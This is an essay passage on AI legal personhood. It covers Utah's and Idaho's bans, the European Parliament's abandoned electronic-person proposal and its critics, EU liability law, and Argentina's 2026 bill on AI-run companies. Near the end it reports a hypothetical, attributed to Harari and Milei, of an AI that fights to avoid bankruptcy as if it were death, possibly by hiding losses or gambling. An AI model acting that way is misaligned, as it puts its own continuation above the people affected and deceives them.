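| Utah, 2024 | Courts, legislators and agencies may not grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, land, weather and other listed things | Signed on 20 March 2024; a court dismissed a challenge in May 2025 without deciding its merits |

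Utah's definition is especially broad. It covers the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, so the law bars giving an AI a company's legal status as well as a human being's. Utah would have to change the law to create an electronic person or adopt Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the Idaho law, said that nonhuman personhood would make people's rights "coequal" with those of animals and AI. She told senators that the agriculture industry had raised the matter with her, but conceded that nobody in Idaho was seeking such personhood. She soon replaced her first bill, which denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that might have included humans and companies. In Utah, Walt Brooks, who told the House that "a person is a person, and a tree is not", said the idea came from a constituent and that he had laughed at it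 until he read about environmentalists using personhood as a "weapon".

The sponsors' accounts of where the bills came from give no reason to credit Smith with either law, although he had asked for much the same rule in Religion & Liberty and one supporter of the Utah bill spoke of preserving human exceptionalism.

Liebman, who supports legal personhood for animals, shows that Nichols's warnings to her colleagues were wrong. Nichols said, for instance, that Texas had nearly given workers' rights to robots in a brothel. A company did plan a robot brothel in Houston, but the city banned it, and Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed rights for the robots.

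Liebman also thinks the laws are confused. By the usual definition of a legal person, the animals that Idaho and Utah protect from cruelty are arguably persons already, because the protection gives them rights. If personhood is instead a bundle of separable rights and duties, the laws leave unclear how much of it an animal or an AI may have, such as whether a judge could grant a sentient robot a right to electricity. Liebman is less convincing when he says that no advocates want nonhumans to have exactly the same rights as people, since Dvorsky's list would have given machines every protection that a citizen has, plus some special ones.

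Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, finds a different inconsistency. Both states have laws that treat embryos as human beings, and their legislators seem to think that being genetically human makes something a person. That standard would exclude AI, but it would also exclude companies, which both states accept as persons.

Kalantry nevertheless also opposes AI personhood, arguing that today's AI has no interests of its own for the law to protect and that personhood could let developers leave victims to sue an AI with too little money to pay them. Requiring the AI to carry assets or insurance doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody yet knows how much harm the AI might do, and the developer will usually have more money than it has set aside for the AI. Smith never raised this objection, but it applies directly to the Parliament's compensation funds.

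## What happened to the proposal after experts and officials criticised it?

The European Commission never proposed a law to create electronic persons, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself decided that AI systems didn't need legal personality. By then Catholic bishops, an EU advisory committee and more than 250 experts had objected. Some of them shared Smith's fears about human rights, but their best arguments addressed questions he had ignored about who would pay for accidents and who would have a reason to prevent them.

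### First reactions in 2017

The Commission's speaker at a seminar in the Parliament responded politely at first, writing in the introduction to *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017) that the Legal Affairs Committee's report came "at the right time" and raised important questions. The Commission responded more fully on 16 May 2017, with measures for machines that people make, own and insure. The National Law Review reported that it announced initiatives that would affect product liability and safety, develop certification and insurance for self-driving cars, and fund research.

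COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, objected to the clause on electronic persons in submissions to both the Commission and the Parliament. The bishops' secretariat argued that only a being with some capacity for freedom can bear responsibility, and that freedom "is more than autonomy". It also feared that robots with legal personality might later acquire a full range of rights in other areas of law. The first argument resembles Smith's argument about moral agency and has the same weakness.

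The bishops made a stronger argument when they added that existing rules, under which humans are ultimately liable, already offered workable solutions. They also rejected applying the rules on animals to robots, arguing that this would move robots towards "the living". But making owners pay for damage their robots do, as they pay for damage their dogs do, doesn't imply that robots are alive.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, trade unions and other groups, seemed less likely to agree. On 31 May, the day the committee held its debate and adopted its opinion, Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) predicted "conflicting views" about legal personality for robots. The committee's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called in EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* for an approach in which "machines remain machines". In a position paper, the EESC (2019)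 opposed legal personality outright because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the cost.

Liability law compensates victims, but it also gives manufacturers and owners a reason to avoid accidents. If a robot's own fund paid instead, they could save money on testing and let the fund cover the resulting accidents. The seriousness of this problem depends on how the fund is financed. A manufacturer that had to top it up after every accident would still have good reason to be careful, but paragraph 59 also allowed for a one-off fee, which would remove much of that reason. This objection is better than the bishops' or Smith's because it identifies a way electronic personhood could get more people hurt.

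### The open letter

Nathalie Nevejans, who teaches law at the University of Artois and sits on the ethics committee of France's research agency CNRS, organised the best-known protest. She had already warned the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee against legal personality for robots in her study *European civil law rules in robotics* (2016), but members voted for the clause anyway. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), Nevejans explained that the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics, which "could include" legal personality for autonomous robots.

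The letter reached the press in April 2018 with 156 signatories from 14 countries, and had 257 by 8 June. The signatories included specialists in robotics, AI, law, ethics and medicine. Euronews headlined its story *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, and its reporter, Cuddy (2018), quoted the experts calling the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". As in 2017, the headline was about rights, although much of the letter was about liability.

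The signatories first disputed the idea that humans could not be held liable for the actions of autonomous, self-learning robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* reported their view that the Parliament had relied on "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots were. Daily Sabah quoted their complaint that lawmakers' perception of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements".

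That criticism was fair in 2018, but it is weaker now. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, so machines that act in ways their makers didn't foresee are no longer science fiction. The signatories' conclusion can still hold, because a legislature can make an owner pay for an accident that nobody foresaw.

They also objected that electronic personhood would shift responsibility from the manufacturer or owner to the robot. This is the same moral hazard the EESC warned of, and it applies most strongly to any version of the proposal that limits the manufacturer's or owner's liability.

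Finally, they argued that no existing model of personhood suited a robot. Treating a robot as a natural person would give it human rights, such as a right to wages or citizenship, which they thought would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. UP' Magazine quoted them as saying that the company model wouldn't work either, because human beings represent and direct a company.

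The letter comes closest to Smith's position in its argument about human rights. Smith feared that robot rights would make human rights depend on ability, while the signatories feared that giving robots human rights would breach the treaties that protect people. Neither fear fits the Parliament's text well, because members had never asked for robots to be treated as natural persons.

Defenders of electronic personhood could answer that they wanted only something like a company's status, which doesn't include citizenship. A law could also supply the missing humans by requiring each robot to have a human representative, much as a child has a guardian. The company objection therefore shows only that an electronic person would need people around it, not that one is impossible. But this answer weakens the defenders' case, because if every robot must have a responsible human anyway, the law could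 simply let the victim sue that human.

A researcher who signed after a seminar at Utrecht University gave further reasons in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). Sybe de Vries, a speaker at the seminar, doubted that the EU had the power to create such a status. The EU can harmonise national laws where its internal market requires it, but a whole new regime of civil law would be hard to justify on that basis. The researcher also found the Parliament's definition of autonomy too loose. Under it, even the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid turn on and off by simple rules, might count as "taking decisions".

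### Legally possible, but unwise

According to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that signed the letter, the signatories held that no existing legal system could provide a basis for robots' legal personality. In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), however, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had already argued that a legislature could make a machine a legal person but shouldn't.

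They expected two kinds of abuse. People might use an electronic person as a shield, letting it take the blame while they kept the profits. Or the electronic person might itself violate somebody's rights, and the victim would have no effective way to hold it to account. They saw only a very doubtful moral benefit to weigh against these abuses, since nobody had shown that machines had interests for the law to protect. Their argument depends only on the harms outweighing the benefits, which a better-designed law could change, whereas Smith's depends on machines being incapable of ever having a mind.

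Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues made a similar argument in *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2018), after a workshop at Princeton that Bryson also attended. They explain the case for personhood well, then reject it. A company lets people pool money for projects too large for any one of them, and it lets an injured person sue a single defendant without finding out which employee was at fault. An electronic person might offer the same advantages.

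They reply that the law already has several ways to compensate victims. For example, someone injured by a self-driving car can sue the manufacturer under strict product liability without showing whether a mechanical part or the AI was defective. The manufacturer then has a reason to find out, because it can recover the money from the AI's developer if the AI was at fault. This leaves the difficult technical investigation to a company that can afford it. Product liability usually doesn't help when software causes only financial loss, but a court could treat the owner as responsible for the AI's conduct, much as an employer is responsible for an employee's.

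Zevenbergen and colleagues name five conditions that AI personhood would have to meet:

- **Technological:** people must be able to say where one AI system ends and another begins.
- **Economic:** supporters must identify who would benefit, and account for the harm to others.
- **Legal:** there must be evidence that current law is inadequate.
- **Moral:** the AI must be able to suffer in some form, and to reason about its own existence and duties.
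- **Social:** it must be possible to assess the concerns raised by AIs that nobody can tell apart from humans.

They name the social condition in their summary but don't develop it. The legal condition is the most useful test of the Parliament's proposal. Members had not met it, because they had said only that existing liability "may not be sufficient". The moral condition seems too strict for a device whose purpose is to pay compensation, though it would make sense for an AI that claimed the rights of a natural person.

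One of their practical objections has also weakened. They wrote in 2018 that AIs could not argue a case or negotiate a settlement, and probably wouldn't be able to soon. Today's language models can do a fair amount of both. But the technological condition has become harder to meet, because one model may now run as thousands of copies that share tools and data.

### The official retreat

The Commission did not propose electronic personhood in its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published on 25 April 2018. It planned to issue guidance on the existing product liability rules and to study further whether they needed to change.

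A group of experts whom the Commission had asked to examine liability for new technologies reported on 21 November 2019 that legal personality for autonomous systems was unnecessary, because the law could attribute the harm to existing people or organisations. They added that a claim against an electronic person would be worthless unless it had money of its own. In practice, the amount in its fund would cap what victims could recover, and victims would then try to get round the cap by suing the people behind the machine. They would be in the same position as the shopkeeper in the earlier delivery robot example, but with a further lawsuit to bring. In January 2020, Agence Europe predicted in *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* that the Commission might now "turn a deaf ear" to the previous Parliament's request.

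The new Parliament, elected in 2019, withdrew the request. In paragraph 7 of its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), members said it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". They reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. They accepted that tracing a particular accident to a particular human decision might be impossible, but thought the law could avoid this problem by holding liable those who create, maintain or control the risk.

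Behind electronic personhood was members' fear in 2017 that a victim might find nobody at fault. In 2020 they addressed this directly by proposing that the operator of a high-risk system be strictly liable, regardless of fault, and be required to carry insurance. For other systems, the law would presume the operator to be at fault unless it could show that it had taken proper care. If a delivery robot knocked someone down after learning a dangerous shortcut, the victim would sue its operator and would not have to prove carelessness.

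The European Parliament adopted this resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, a far larger majority than in 2017. On the same day, 20 October 2020, it passed a second resolution, *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies*, by 612 votes to 66. According to Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework*, the second resolution also says AI should not have legal personality.

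Members kept some of the proposals in paragraph 59, including compulsory insurance. The draft law attached to the liability resolution would also have capped an operator's strict liability. But members opposed a publicly funded EU compensation scheme.

### What the EU did instead

The Parliament's plan to make operators strictly liable never became law. Instead, the EU revised its product liability rules in a 2024 directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, which was the problem with the delivery robot's shortcut.

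The directive covers injury, but not damage to property used only for business. If a robot crashed into a shop, an injured customer could use the new rules against the manufacturer, but the shopkeeper would have to rely on national law to claim for damage to the building and stock.

In 2022 the Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove fault, such as an operator's carelessness. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against operators therefore still depend largely on the country where the accident happens, a problem similar to the one Delvaux complained about in 2016.

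The AI Act, also adopted in 2024, mainly aims to prevent harm. It places duties on the people and organisations that supply or use AI, and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Europe's robotics frontier*, a post on the Commission's discussion site Futurium, calls the Act the core of the EU's approach to robots but finds the rules as a whole fragmented. Neither the Act nor the new product liability directive creates an electronic person.

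### Did the critics change the outcome?

Critics certainly affected the debate. The Utrecht researchers held their seminar because of the open letter, and at least one of them signed it as a result. It's much harder to show that the letter changed the Commission's policy. The Commission had turned to product liability and insurance in May 2017, almost a year before the letter. Its strategy came out less than two weeks after Euronews reported on the letter, which left little time to change it. Although Nevejans feared that the strategy might include legal personality, she didn't say that any draft had done so.

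The evidence of influence on the Parliament in 2020 is better. The resolution opens with a list of documents that members took into account, including the expert group's report, and members repeated the report's conclusion about personality almost exactly. The list also includes Nevejans's 2016 study, but not the open letter. Her study can't explain the reversal by itself, because the Parliament had it before the 2017 vote. The critics probably helped to defeat an option in which the Commission had never shown much interest, and the expert group probably gave members a respectable reason to drop it.

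Nothing suggests that Smith played any part. The resolution's operative reasons are about liability. The passage closest to his view is a recital in the draft law, which says that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience" and exist only to serve humanity.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

No EU institution appears to have revived electronic personhood by late 2026. The most ambitious recent proposal comes from Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, wants to let AI run companies. His government sent Congress a bill to reform company law on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

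The bill would permit what the government calls non-human corporations. AI agents could manage such a company, sign its contracts and hold its assets, and it would not need any human shareholders. BusinessDay points out that the legal person would be the company, not the AI that runs it. The Parliament's 2017 clause would have given the status to the robot itself. The difference may be small in practice, since an AI in full control of a company could use the company's rights much as if they were its own.

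The first version of the bill required even the most autonomous type of company to have a human representative for acts that need a person's signature, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The company also needed a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI might break the law more readily than human executives because, unlike them, it cannot go to prison. The Buenos Aires Herald article *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports the exchange, which began in the Financial Times. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also opposed the plan, writing that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

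Milei replied in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that greater risks strengthen the case for legal personality. He argued that a company has assets a victim can claim, which he preferred to "no protection at all". This closely resembles the argument for a robot's compensation fund, and Kalantry's objection applies to both, because the people who own or operate the AI may have more money than its company does.

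Milei also noticed a tension in Harari's position. Harari had said that an AI would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, because bankruptcy would be like death for it. Milei answered that, if so, AI-run companies should be more cautious than human-run ones. His reply is clever but not reassuring, because a manager desperate to avoid bankruptcy may hide losses or gamble with the remaining money, and an AI that someone can copy into a new company might have little to fear from bankruptcy.

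In August the government conceded the main point when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, told a committee that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. She was answering criticism from invited speakers, so the link between the objections and the change is clear here, unlike in Brussels. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also attributes the change to several weeks of objections.

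iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that this responsible person could be a human being or another legal person, and that the full Senate would not take up the bill before the second week of September. Bullrich promised "concrete, physical, human" control, but the final wording was still to come. If the law accepts a second company as the responsible person, and that company has no money either, a victim could win in court and still collect nothing.
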